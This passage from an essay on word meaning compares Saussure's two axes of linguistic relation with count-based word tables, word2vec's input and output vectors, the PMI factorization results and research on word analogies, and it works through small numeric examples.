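The document tables clearly won only on the association test, and Sahlgren's interpretation of that result is partly circular. He acknowledges that the norms contain both relations, since "evil" combines with "demon" while "devil" could replace "demon". He then concludes that the norms are mostly syntagmatic, partly because the sentence table matched them best. That reasoning assumes that the sentence table captures syntagmatic relations, which the test was supposed to establish.

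Priming experiments, in which people respond to a word faster after seeing a related one, provide a test that depends less on sorting people's answers afterwards, because the experimenters choose the pairs in advance. In *Contrasting Syntagmatic and Paradigmatic Relations*, Lapesa, Evert and Schulte im Walde (2014) evaluated a large range of models on two sets of priming data that covered both relations. They varied the models' settings to find out which features of distribution characterise each relation. Their conclusion contradicts Rapp and Sahlgren, who had held that second-order statistics capture mainly paradigmatic relations and that syntagmatic ones require first-order statistics.

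Rosell, Hassel and Kann (2009) found a discrepancy in the other direction. They clustered Swedish words and compared the clusters with a dictionary of synonyms that members of the public had graded. Models based on which words appear together did better than models based on which words appear in similar contexts. Synonyms are the standard example of a paradigmatic relation, so Sahlgren's account predicts the reverse. Rosell and colleagues evaluated the grouping of a whole vocabulary, whereas a TOEFL question concerns only five words, so a model could be good at picking the best of four candidates and still group the vocabulary badly.

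### What the choice of context changes

Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the window. In the invented text "hungry wolf howls nearby", a window of one word on each side gives "hungry" the neighbour "wolf", and "wolf" the neighbours "hungry" and "howls". The two words share no neighbours, so their cosine is 0. If the window covers the whole text, they share two of their three neighbours, "howls" and "nearby", and their cosine is 0.67. In a wide window, words that occur together automatically share neighbours, so a second-order count picks up syntagmatic relations too.

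Sahlgren's results follow this pattern. A window of one word on each side was best for matching parts of speech, two or three words were best for synonyms, and about nine were best for the association norms. His document tables show a similar effect, with sentences matching the association norms better than sections did (15.4 against 13.4 per cent) and sections doing better on the mixed thesaurus. Few researchers had given a theoretical reason for the window they used, and their choices ranged from three words to a hundred. The best argument for a narrow window may be an experiment by Kaplan (1955), later replicated, in which readers could almost always tell which sense of an ambiguous word was meant from the two words on either side of it.

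Compression also blurs the split. LSA starts from a document table, so on Sahlgren's account it should be good at syntagmatic relations and poor at synonyms. Without compression, it scored only 36 per cent on the TOEFL synonym questions. But LSA normally compresses the table by singular value decomposition, which replaces each row with a much shorter vector and brings together words that occur in similar documents, even if they never share one. With compression, LSA scored 64.4 per cent. Sahlgren calls the result a "poor man's" version of paradigmatic relations. The type of table a set of vectors was built from is therefore not enough to tell which relations the vectors capture.

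Word order adds less than one might expect. In Sahlgren's synonym test, windows that covered only the words to the left or only those to the right did worse than windows that covered both sides. The best left-hand window was two words long and the best right-hand window three, but a window combining these lengths scored only 67.5 per cent. Sahlgren reports that recording the direction of each neighbour improved paradigmatic vectors, but recording the full word order didn't. Labelling words with their part of speech usually made the vectors worse, because it split the counts for one word among several entries and left less evidence for each.

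A more selective approach counts only words with a grammatical link to the target. In "the wolf that escaped from the zoo was hungry", "wolf" is the subject of "hungry" although six words separate them. In 2008, Sahlgren saw little evidence that such contexts were better than plain windows. According to Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings*, vectors from plain windows reflect shared topics more strongly, while vectors from grammatical links emphasise words that function alike.

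In their own study, they gave each word a separate vector for each grammatical role. They used a parser, a program that marks the grammatical links in a sentence, on about 103 million words of Wikipedia, then built the vectors in four ways, two from PMI tables and two with word2vec. A word's neighbours often changed with its role. When "bank" modifies another noun, as in "bank loan", its neighbours include "insurance" and "mortgage". When it is part of a phrase attached to a verb, as in "camped on the bank", they include "estuary" and "valley". "File" is close to "document" and "diary" as the object of a verb, but to "lodge" and "submit" as a verb with its own object.

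Phan-Tat and colleagues chose the 30 ambiguous words in these comparisons by hand, so the examples don't show how common such clean separations are. But across the vocabulary, they also found little overlap between a word's ten nearest neighbours in one role and its ten nearest neighbours in another. The average overlap was between 0.05 and 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means identical lists.

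They also compared the vectors with human ratings from the WordSimilarity-353 collection, which researchers have divided into pairs that test similarity and pairs that test relatedness. The vectors agreed better with the similarity ratings in all 14 roles with enough data. For nouns as objects of verbs, the best PMI table had a correlation of 0.61 with the similarity ratings and 0.25 with the relatedness ratings. Since the study includes no window-based vectors for comparison, it is unclear how much the grammatical links contributed to this gap.

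### How separate the two axes are

Sahlgren concluded that the two kinds of table differ in degree. He describes a continuum from syntagmatic to paradigmatic relations and leaves open whether anyone could build a table, or even a test, that contains only one type of relation.

The results for "bank" suggest why a complete separation is unlikely. The members of a paradigm compete for a position, and the surrounding words define that position. "Bank" competes with "insurance" in one position and with "estuary" in another, so one can't collect its competitors without first deciding which words it combines with. As with *défaire*, the two relations depend on each other, so overlap between the tables doesn't count against Saussure's version of the two-axes claim. His version requires two kinds of relation, and the neighbours of "knife" and the part-of-speech scores are fair evidence that both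 exist.

The paradigmatic side of Sahlgren's scheme corresponds less clearly to Saussure's associative relation, which links words in a speaker's memory. Asking thousands of people for the first related word that comes to mind measures such links about as directly as any test one could design, and direct co-occurrence matched their answers almost twice as well as shared neighbours did. Sahlgren's scheme fits the later, narrower notion of a paradigm much better. His preparation of the text also excluded part of Saussure's associative relation, since reducing words to their base forms merges "teach" with "taught". If association in memory depends partly on which words people have met together, the relation that Saussure placed outside the sentence depends a good deal on which words occur together within sentences.

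The two kinds of relation may not need separate tables. Samir, Beekhuizen and Stevenson used word2vec's vectors to measure both substitutability and co-occurrence, and applied the two measures to findings from priming experiments. Mickus, however, holds that models that predict words capture only the paradigmatic axis.

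## word2vec: two vectors for every word

Whether a word-prediction program captures one axis or both depends on which of its vectors researchers compare. Google's word2vec learns two vectors for every word, an input vector for predicting other words from it and an output vector for predicting the word itself. By default, the software discards the output vectors after training, so most research on its "word vectors" concerns only the input vectors.

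### How the program learns

*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes the *skip-gram* method. A program moves through a text one word at a time and learns to predict the words on either side. In "the hungry wolf howls", with a window of one word on each side, it should predict "hungry" and "howls" from "wolf". To score "hungry" as a neighbour of "wolf", the program takes the dot product of the input vector of "wolf" and the output vector of "hungry". It multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, as in the top line of the cosine formula.

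In the basic version, turning this score into a probability requires scoring every other word in the vocabulary too, which is impractical with vocabularies of 100,000 to 10 million words. Mikolov and colleagues therefore gave the program an easier task, telling real pairs of words from random ones. They called this method *negative sampling*. Each round has four steps.

1. Take a real pair from the text, such as "wolf" and "hungry", and compute the dot product $x$ of the first word's input vector and the second word's output vector.
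2. Turn $x$ into a probability that the pair is real, using $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12.
3. Draw $k$ words at random, say "invoice" and "Tuesday", and score each of them as a neighbour of "wolf" in the same way.
4. Adjust all these vectors slightly, so that the probability goes up for the real pair and down for the random ones.

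In symbols, with $w$ for the input vector, $c$ for the output vector of the real neighbour and $c_1$ to $c_k$ for those of the random words, the program tries to make this sum as large as possible:

$$\log\sigma(w\cdot c)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-w\cdot c_i)$$

For a real pair, the program moves the two vectors a little towards each other, in proportion to the error. If it already gives "wolf" and "hungry" a probability of 0.88, the error is only 0.12 and the vectors barely move.

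Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 random words per real one worked well for small collections of text, and that 2 to 5 could be enough for large ones. They got the best results by drawing random words according to frequency raised to the power 3/4, so that a word 16 times as common as another is drawn only 8 times as often. They also deleted most occurrences of very common words. With their usual setting, a word that makes up 1 per cent of the text loses about 97 per cent of its occurrences. Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, point out that the software deletes these occurrences before it forms the windows, so windows reach further than their nominal size and the resulting similarities have more to do with topic.

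Goldberg and Levy note that without the random pairs, the program could succeed by giving every word the same vector, long enough for every dot product to be about 40, which makes every probability practically 1. They also suggest why each word has two vectors, which the earlier literature had assumed without explaining. The word "dog" seldom occurs near another "dog", so its score with itself should be low. But if "dog" had a single vector, this score would be a sum of squares, which can't be negative, so the probability could never be below 0.5.

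The same difficulty affects any two words that can replace each other but seldom occur together. If each word has only one vector, and the vectors for "hungry" and "thirsty" are similar, their dot product is high and the model predicts that they occur together.

### From prediction back to counting

Goldberg and Levy wrote of why this procedure gives similar vectors to words of similar meaning: "Good question. We don't really know." Later in 2014 they gave part of an answer in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, where they worked out the score that the program should ideally give to each pair.

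Suppose that a pair occurs $n$ times in the text and that the program draws it $m$ times at random. The pair then contributes $n\log\sigma(x)+m\log\sigma(-x)$ to the total. Raising the score $x$ improves the first term and worsens the second, and the two effects balance when $e^x=n/m$. If the program draws random words in proportion to their frequency, $m$ is on average $k$ times the number of meetings that chance predicts. The ideal score is therefore

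$$w\cdot c=\log\frac{n}{m}=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

Logarithms here are natural. For a pair that occurs eight times as often as chance predicts, the PMI is $\log 8 \approx 2.08$ (3 in base 2). With five random words per real one, the ideal score is $2.08-1.61=0.47$. For a pair that never occurs, the ideal score is minus infinity, so training keeps lowering its score.

The program can reach these ideal scores only if its vectors are long enough to set each score independently. Levy and Goldberg used a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which makes about 36 billion pairs, and a few hundred numbers per word can't reproduce all their scores. Because frequent pairs weigh more in training, most of the error falls on rare ones.

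Levy and Goldberg also built the table directly, subtracting $\log k$ from each PMI and replacing negative results with zero. Its rows, used as word vectors, did slightly better than word2vec on tests of word similarity. So for word similarity, word2vec uses no information beyond the pair counts that researchers were already collecting in tables in the 1990s.

The formula relates an input vector to an output vector, so it describes direct co-occurrence. It is less informative about comparisons between input vectors, which is what most people use word2vec for. It does imply that if two words have the same PMI with every word in the vocabulary, their input vectors have the same dot product with every output vector. The two input vectors must then be identical, as long as the output vectors point in enough different directions. Levy and Goldberg found it intuitive that words with merely similar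 contexts should have similar vectors, but they knew of no formal proof.

### The closed form

Levy and Goldberg's result left open which compromise the program makes when its vectors are too short. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved this for a close relative of word2vec. They made three simplifications. They replaced the logarithms in the training objective with a polynomial approximation, they weighted the pairs so that frequent ones no longer dominate, and they gave each word one vector for both roles. Training then amounts to finding vectors whose dot products come as close as possible to the entries of a table called $M^\star$:

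$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together, and $P_iP_j$ is what that probability would be if they were independent. The entry is 0 for a pair that co-occurs as often as chance predicts. For a pair that co-occurs twice as often, it is 0.67, close to the PMI of 0.69. The two measures differ most for a pair that never co-occurs, which has an entry of −2 but a PMI of minus infinity.

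The solution uses the *eigenvectors* of this table. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows. Each eigenvector describes a pattern across the vocabulary, in which some words score high and others low. Adding up all the patterns, each weighted by its eigenvalue, gives back the whole table. Karkada and colleagues proved that vectors of 200 numbers keep the 200 patterns with the largest eigenvalues. A word's position along each pattern is its score in that pattern times the square root of the eigenvalue.

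They trained on two billion words of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000. The leading patterns correspond to common topics in an encyclopedia. The words nearest to the first are names such as "jones" and "scott", which fit biographies. "Government" and "council" are nearest to the second, "adjacent" and "bay" to the third, and "combat" and "artillery" to the tenth. The hundredth has no obvious theme. During training, the model learns these patterns one at a time, starting with the largest.

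The simplified version approximates word2vec well. On WordSimilarity-353, word2vec's scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with human ratings, compared with 0.68 for vectors computed directly from $M^\star$. On MEN, another collection of rated pairs, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.76. Factoring the raw PMI table in the same way gave only 0.22 on WordSimilarity-353 and 0.45 on MEN, because most of the factorization's capacity goes to fitting pairs that rarely co-occur.

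Computing and factoring $M^\star$ took about ten minutes on a consumer graphics card. Because the method needs only counts, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) could use it to predict how the names of months are arranged. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) did the same for kinds of plant and animal.

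### Factoring four words

The corpus of "hungry wolf", "thirsty wolf", "hungry lion" and "thirsty lion" is small enough to factor by hand. The earlier calculation for this corpus counted texts, but word2vec uses pairs of neighbouring words to calculate how often two words would occur together by chance. The four texts contain eight such pairs, counting each in both directions. "Wolf" comes first in two of the eight and "hungry" comes second in two, so the expected number of pairs of "wolf" with "hungry" is $8\times\tfrac14\times\tfrac14=0.5$. The actual number is 1, so their PMI is $\log_2(1/0.5)=1$. Every other pair that occurs has the same PMI, and pairs that never occur are given the usual zero, so the word table of ones and zeros is also a table of PMI values.

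This table has two patterns with non-zero eigenvalues, +2 and −2. In the first, all four words score 0.5. In the second, the adjectives score 0.5 and the nouns −0.5. Each entry in the table equals the sum, over both patterns, of the eigenvalue times the two words' scores. For "hungry" and "wolf", the sum is $2\times0.5\times0.5+(-2)\times0.5\times(-0.5)=1$, and for "hungry" and "thirsty" it is $2\times0.5\times0.5+(-2)\times0.5\times0.5=0$.

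Multiplying each score by $\sqrt2$, the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value, gives the vector coordinates, so a score of 0.5 becomes 0.71. This scaling leaves out the minus sign of the second eigenvalue. The 2026 paper by Karkada and colleagues shows that the sign can be included in one of the two sets of vectors, so that the output vectors equal the input vectors with the sign of some coordinates reversed.

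| | Input vector | Output vector |
|---|---|---|
| hungry, thirsty | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| wolf, lion | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |

The output vector of "wolf" is the same as the input vector of "hungry". So in this example, a word's output vector lies among the input vectors of the words it occurs with. All the vectors have length 1, so their dot products equal their cosines.

| Pair | Input with input | Input with output | One vector for both roles (dot product) |
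|---|---|---|---|
| hungry, thirsty | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| hungry, wolf | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Comparing input vectors finds words that can replace each other (Sahlgren's paradigmatic relation), while comparing an input vector with an output vector finds words that occur together (his syntagmatic relation). Both relations come from the same set of counts.

The last column shows the result when each word has only one vector. No set of single vectors can reproduce a negative eigenvalue, for the same reason that "dog" can't get a low score with itself. Only the first pattern remains, in which all four words are alike. Every pair therefore scores 0.5, and the vectors no longer show whether two words combine or compete.

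Real vocabularies have many such patterns. Karkada and colleagues found only 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues in the 10,000-word Wikipedia table, yet their one-vector model matched word2vec on the human ratings. This may be partly because WordSimilarity-353 mixes the two relations. Karkada and colleagues also counted neighbours over a wide context of 32 words, which favours patterns of topic.

### The neighbours of "yale"

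Mitra, Nalisnick and colleagues (2016), in *A Dual Embedding Space Model for Document Ranking*, kept both sets of vectors to see whether the output vectors would help a search engine. They trained the version of word2vec that predicts a missing word from the words around it, using about 619 million Bing queries. The nearest neighbours of "yale" by cosine similarity were as follows.

| Comparison | Nearest to "yale", after the word itself |
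|---|---|
| Input with input | harvard, nyu, cornell, tulane, tufts |
| Output with output | uconn, harvard, tulane, nyu, tufts |
| Input with output | faculty, alumni, orientation, haven, graduate |

The first two rows list other universities. The third lists words that people type together with "yale", including "haven", from New Haven, the city where Yale is. The rapper Eminem gives a similar result, with "rihanna" and "kanye" among the input neighbours and "rap" and "tracklist" among the output ones. Mitra and colleagues give these lists for only three words, as illustrations, so the results of their search experiments are better evidence.

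They reasoned that a page about Yale, unlike one that merely mentions it, should contain words such as "faculty" and "alumni". They reordered the pages that Bing had returned for 7,741 queries and compared the order with human judgements, using a score out of 100 that rewards putting relevant pages near the top. Comparing input with output vectors scored 47.9, input with input 46.4, and a standard formula based on counting the query's words 44.8. The advantage disappeared when the task was to find relevant pages in the whole collection. In one example, a passage about Oxford scored almost as high for the query "cambridge" as a passage about Cambridge, because the two names appear near many of the same words.

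Torabi Asr, Zinkov and Jones (2018), in *Querying Word Embeddings for Similarity and Relatedness*, tested the division on human judgements that separate similarity from relatedness more carefully. For similarity, they used SimLex-999, whose raters were told to ignore mere relatedness. "Coast" and "shore" score 9.00, while "clothes" and "closet" score 1.96, against 8.00 in WordSimilarity-353. For relatedness, they used an experiment in which people saw the names of 100 objects and had to give words that were related but not similar. They trained skip-gram on Wikipedia and measured how well each comparison ranked the pairs.

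| Human data | Window | Input with input | Input with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings | 3 words | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Similarity ratings | 10 words | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Related words people named | 3 words | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Related words people named | 10 words | 0.23 | 0.26 |

Each comparison does better on the relation it should capture, but the gaps are modest and shrink as the window widens. One would expect them to shrink if words that occur together in a wide window also share neighbours. The correlations for relatedness are low throughout. Torabi Asr and colleagues think this test is harder because every pair in it is related to some degree.

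They also found that direction matters. With the narrow window, pairing the prompt's input vector with the response's output vector gave 0.24, and the reverse gave 0.20. They compare this to free association, in which "stork" makes people think of "baby" far more often than the reverse. But PMI is the same in both directions, so a perfect factorisation of it would show no such difference. The difference must come from something else, perhaps the lengths of the vectors or the adjusted frequencies that word2vec uses to draw its random words.

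These results favour the two-axes claim, and in one respect they are better evidence than Sahlgren's tables. His two tables counted different things, whereas here the counts and training are the same and only the choice of vectors changes. The results also suggest that Mickus is right about the vectors people normally use. Input vectors compared with one another mostly reflect which words can fill the same position. But the model also stores which words combine, in the relation between its two sets of vectors.

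### What training leaves open

Rotating all the vectors together changes neither the cosines nor the program's predictions, which fits the difference claim. For the one-vector model, Karkada and colleagues proved that any two best solutions differ only by a rotation or a reflection.

With two vectors per word, the vectors can change in many more ways without affecting the model's predictions. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every input vector in the four-word example and halve the second, then do the reverse to the output vectors. "Hungry" now has the input vector (1.41, 0.35) and "wolf" the output vector (0.35, 1.41). Their dot product is still $0.5+0.5=1$, and the dot product of every other input and output vector is also unchanged, so the model makes exactly the same predictions. But the cosine between the input vectors of "hungry" and "wolf" has gone from 0 to 0.88. Halving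 the first coordinate and doubling the second would have made it −0.88.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that this is a general problem for models that learn by factoring a table. The learned dot products are unique, but the cosines can be arbitrary. Karkada and colleagues (2026) state that in word2vec's simplified relative with two vectors per word, one can multiply the input vectors by any invertible matrix without changing the dot products, as long as one applies the matching inverse to the output vectors.

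Word2vec's cosines agree with human ratings too well to be random, probably because of how the model is trained. In the simplified model, if the two sets of vectors start out balanced, meaning that neither is stretched relative to the other, training in very small steps keeps them balanced. Balance also mattered when Levy and Goldberg factored a PMI table directly. Splitting the size of each pattern evenly between the two sets of vectors worked much better on tests of meaning than giving it all to the input side, though they had no theoretical explanation for this. So a cosine of 0.6 between two input vectors depends partly on the corpus and partly on training decisions that have nothing to do with language.

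This is a problem for anyone who wants to base the difference claim on a map of word vectors, because the distances on the map are not entirely facts about the language. But an input vector's scores with all the output vectors don't change under any of these transformations, so one can compare two words by their full lists of scores instead. In the example, the lists for "hungry" and "thirsty" are identical, and the lists for "hungry" and "wolf" have a cosine of 0, however much one stretches the coordinates. Comparing lists is also closer to Saussure's idea of value, because each list covers the whole vocabulary.

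Some remedies change the model. Giving each word only one vector determines the cosines, but the model then couldn't distinguish how "hungry" relates to "thirsty" from how it relates to "wolf". Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies to Steck and colleagues that the problem is the training objective, not the cosine, and proves that the ambiguity disappears if all vectors must have length 1. The cosine then ranks neighbours in the same order as ordinary distance does. word2vec doesn't impose this condition during training, and scaling its finished vectors to length 1 doesn't help, because the cosine already divides by length.

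## Analogies between word pairs and between subject areas

The Greek verb forms *éphēn* ("I was saying") and *éstēn* ("I stood") are built the same way, yet *éphēn* is an imperfect and *éstēn* an aorist, which are different past tenses. Saussure explains the difference in the *Course* by how each relates to other forms. *Éphēn* is an imperfect because of its place in a proportion, in which the present *phēmí* ("I say") is to *éphēn* as *deíknūmi* ("I show") is to its imperfect *edeíknūn*. *Éstēn* has no present like *phēmí*.

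Saussure writes the German pair *Nacht : Nächte* ("night : nights") as a formula, a/b, and adds that neither a nor b is a simple term, because each results from a set of relations. The same difference recurs in *Hand : Hände* and *Gast : Gäste* ("guest : guests"). German *e* alternates with *i* both in *geben : gibt* ("give : gives") and in *Feld : Gefilde* ("field : open country"), but a rule emerges only when one compares *geben : gibt* with *helfen : hilft* ("help : helps"), where the vowel change marks the same grammatical difference.

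Speakers can also use a proportion to make a word. Latin once had *honos* ("honour") with the accusative *honorem*. Speakers made *honor* on the pattern of *orator* and *oratorem*, and it replaced *honos*. The difference claim is most testable here. If a word's value consists in its relations to other words, three members of a proportion should be enough to find the fourth.

### King, man, woman

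Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, turned proportions into arithmetic on vectors. To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", they scaled all the vectors to length 1, computed

$$y = x_{\text{king}} - x_{\text{man}} + x_{\text{woman}}$$

and looked for the word whose vector had the highest cosine with $y$. They reported that the result was very close to "queen". If the equation holds exactly, the four words are the corners of a parallelogram, and the step from "man" to "woman" (the *offset*) is the same as the step from "king" to "queen".

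Their vectors came from a recurrent neural network trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. Such a network reads a text word by word and keeps a running record of the sentence. They tested the vectors on 8,000 grammatical questions such as "year is to years as law is to what?". The longest vectors, with 1,600 numbers each, gave the right answer 39.6 per cent of the time. The best LSA vectors reached 16.5 per cent, and guessing would get a small fraction of 1 per cent. "Year" and "years" are unrelated symbols to the network, so it can't use their shared spelling. Saussure's proportions hold between sounds as well as between ideas, whereas the network could learn them only from the surrounding words.

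In one respect, a parallelogram is better evidence for the difference claim than a cosine. Stretching word2vec's coordinates can change a cosine without altering any prediction, but it preserves exact parallelograms because equal vector differences stay equal. Real parallelograms are only approximate, though, and the method still picks its answer by cosine, so the scores depend on how training happened to stretch the vectors.

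### How much of the question the method uses

Because all the vectors have length 1, the word with the highest cosine to $y$ is also the word with the highest value of

$$\cos(x,\text{king})-\cos(x,\text{man})+\cos(x,\text{woman})$$

"Queen" can be the top-ranked answer to "king − man + woman" because it is close to "king" and fairly close to "woman", even if the four words form nothing like a parallelogram.

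Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how often a program answers an analogy question with one of the question's own words. He trained three sets of skip-gram vectors that differed only in window size and tested them on the standard Google analogy test. Most researchers bar the program from answering with any of the three words in the question. When Linzen allowed these answers, the program gave the third word ("king" in "man is to woman as king is to what?") 93 per cent of the time and the second word 5 per cent of the time.

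He then kept the ban but ignored part of the question. Some of the overall scores below were calculated by subtraction from the ones he reports.

| What the program computes | Window of 2 words | Window of 5 words | Window of 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| king − man + woman | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| king + woman | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| king only | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

For plurals, ignoring the first two words of the question and choosing the nearest neighbour of the third was right 70 per cent of the time with the five-word window. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it was still right 45 per cent of the time. A high score on plurals may therefore show only that singular and plural forms, such as "banana" and "bananas", lie near each other.

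The full method beat the shortcuts in every category. Its margin was widest with the smallest window, even though that window had the lowest score overall. This fits Sahlgren's finding that narrow windows favour the paradigmatic relation, since "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" can fill the same positions in a sentence.

Linzen also reversed the questions. A consistent offset should work equally well in both directions, but scores fell by 0.11 on average. Going from a well-known capital to its country succeeded 90 per cent of the time, and going from the country to its capital 53 per cent. For American cities and their states, the figures were 69 and 17 per cent. A single offset can't link every city to its state, even in principle. Los Angeles and Sacramento are both in California, so they would need the same vector for one offset to lead from each of them to "California".

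### Which relations have an offset

The Google test's choice of relations also inflated the method's scores. More than half of its questions about meaning concern capitals and countries. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a more balanced set, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, divided equally among inflection (*follow : followed*), derivation (*life : lifeless*), and relations that a dictionary (*sofa : couch*) or an encyclopedia (*fox : den*) would record. They trained vectors with GloVe, which, like word2vec, learns from co-occurrence. The vectors correctly answered 80.4 per cent of the Google questions but 28.5 per cent of the BATS questions.

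The averages hide a very wide spread. These are scores for their best vectors built by compressing a PMI table:

| Relation | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | Greece, Athens | 77% |
| Regular plural | student, students | 71% |
| Two-way opposites | up, down | 33% |
| Male and female | actor, actress | 25% |
| Exact synonyms | sofa, couch | 16% |
| Whole and part | car, engine | 3% |
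| Noun and *-less* | life, lifeless | 0% |
| Animal and shelter | fox, den | 0% |

The program's results on the category that includes "king" and "queen" were middling at best. When it got a question about meaning wrong, it typically answered with another form of a word in the question, such as "potatoes" when the right answer was "brown".

Gladkova and colleagues were puzzled that synonyms do so badly in analogy tests, since word vectors are good at recognising them. But synonymy runs in both directions. If adding a fixed offset to "sofa" gave "couch", adding it to "couch" would have to give "sofa", which is possible only if the offset is zero. The same is true of opposites. Saussure never put synonyms into a proportion. He described *redouter* and *craindre* as limiting each other, and there is no reason why every pair of synonyms should divide its shared meaning in the same way. Low scores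 on these relations show only that the vectors don't encode them as an offset, and the vectors may still contain the information in another form.

A better question is whether the offsets within a relation are more alike than those between mismatched pairs. Mismatched pairs can also have similar offsets. If countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another, the step from "France" to "Beijing" will resemble the step from "China" to "Paris". *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) therefore compares real pairs with pairs whose second words were reassigned at random. Its *pairing consistency score* is the chance that two real offsets are more nearly parallel than two shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 means that the real pairing makes no difference.

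| BATS relations, word2vec | Questions answered correctly | Average cosine of real offsets | Average cosine of shuffled offsets | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 69% | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Derivation | 16% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Encyclopedic | 20% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Lexical | 6% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

Fournier and colleagues conclude that word vectors do contain regular offsets but that the usual test is a poor way to find them. Encyclopedic relations score slightly higher than derivation on that test, whereas derivation scores clearly higher on the shuffled comparison. The input embeddings of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, show the same split between grammar and meaning, with scores of 0.65 for inflection, 0.73 for derivation and 0.51 for both kinds of meaning. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, reports that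 language models also generally do worse on sets of analogy questions that contain only analogies of meaning than on sets that include grammatical ones.

The grammatical results are close to what Saussure described. *Hand : Hände* and *Gast : Gäste* cross two of his associative series, words with a common stem and words with a common ending. The series of endings shows up fairly reliably as a direction in the vectors. On this evidence, the vectors for "Paris" and "France" encode that Paris is a capital and France is a country much more clearly than they encode that Paris is the capital of France.

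### Why parallelograms form

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain the offsets by assuming that each word has two-valued attributes, such as royal or not royal, masculine or feminine, singular or plural. Each attribute independently multiplies the chance that the word will occur with any other word. Because PMI is a logarithm, the PMI between two words is a sum with one term for each attribute.

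In an invented example with two attributes, being royal adds 3 to a word's PMI with "throne", and not being royal subtracts 1. Being masculine adds 2 to its PMI with "beard", and being feminine subtracts 2.

| | throne | beard |
|---|---|---|
| king | 3 | 2 |
| man | −1 | 2 |
| woman | −1 | −2 |
| queen | 3 | −2 |

Subtracting "man" from "king" removes the masculine term and leaves only the difference between royal and not royal, (4, 0). Adding this to "woman" gives (3, −2), the row for "queen". The same cancellation happens in every column, however many words the table has, so the parallelogram is exact. It would not be exact if the attributes interacted, for example if "queen" also occurred often with "chess" or "bee" for reasons unrelated to royalty or sex.

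In this model, the parallelogram also holds when the vectors are much shorter than the rows of the table. According to their closed form, word vectors keep the table's leading patterns. The PMI table for words with $d$ attributes has at most $d+1$ patterns, and each depends additively on the attributes. With eight attributes, which can distinguish 256 words, vectors of about eight numbers are therefore enough for perfect analogies.

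Without the logarithm, the table also has patterns for combinations of attributes, such as being both royal and feminine. Vectors with more dimensions capture these patterns and no longer form parallelograms. Korchinski and colleagues found a corresponding difference in Wikipedia, where vectors from the logarithmic table solved more of the Google analogy questions than vectors from the raw table.

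An earlier proof, *Analogies Explained* (2019), also starts from vectors that factor a PMI table and works out explicit error terms. It ties the result to the conditions under which a group of words can paraphrase a single word. The attribute model adds a reason to expect those conditions to hold, and it predicts the vectors' lengths.

No language has a word for every combination of attributes. Korchinski and colleagues therefore took twelve attributes, which make 4,096 possible words, deleted 85 per cent of the words at random and added noise to the rest. Analogies still worked very well.

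They can also explain an odd result from 2020. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos removed from a corpus every co-occurrence of masculine words with their feminine partners, such as "king" with "queen", and the analogies persisted. In a model with eight attributes, this deletion affects only 256 of the table's 65,536 cells. A word's gender affects how it occurs with the whole vocabulary, so the remaining cells still contain the contrast. When Korchinski and colleagues made the same kind of deletion in the Wikipedia counts, accuracy hardly fell.

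This is good evidence for Saussure's view that a word's value depends on everything around it. The relation between "king" and "queen" can hold even if the two words never appear together. But the model may seem to undermine his claim that language contains only differences, because it starts from attributes, which look like positive qualities. Korchinski and colleagues took the idea of attributes from psychology experiments in which people describe things by listing their features.

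A structuralist could reply that an attribute in this model is only a two-way contrast, with no content apart from its effect on which words occur together. Swapping the labels "masculine" and "feminine" would not change any vector. I think the reply works for the mathematics, but it doesn't explain why English has these contrasts. An obvious candidate explanation is that people know actual men, women and kings.

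The model also suggests why BATS scores are so uneven. Being plural is close to a single attribute that thousands of nouns share, whereas a fox and its den differ in nearly everything, and their differences are not the same as those between a bee and its hive. Korchinski and colleagues note that the model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that are themselves arranged in a hierarchy.

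### A linearity test that almost any vectors pass

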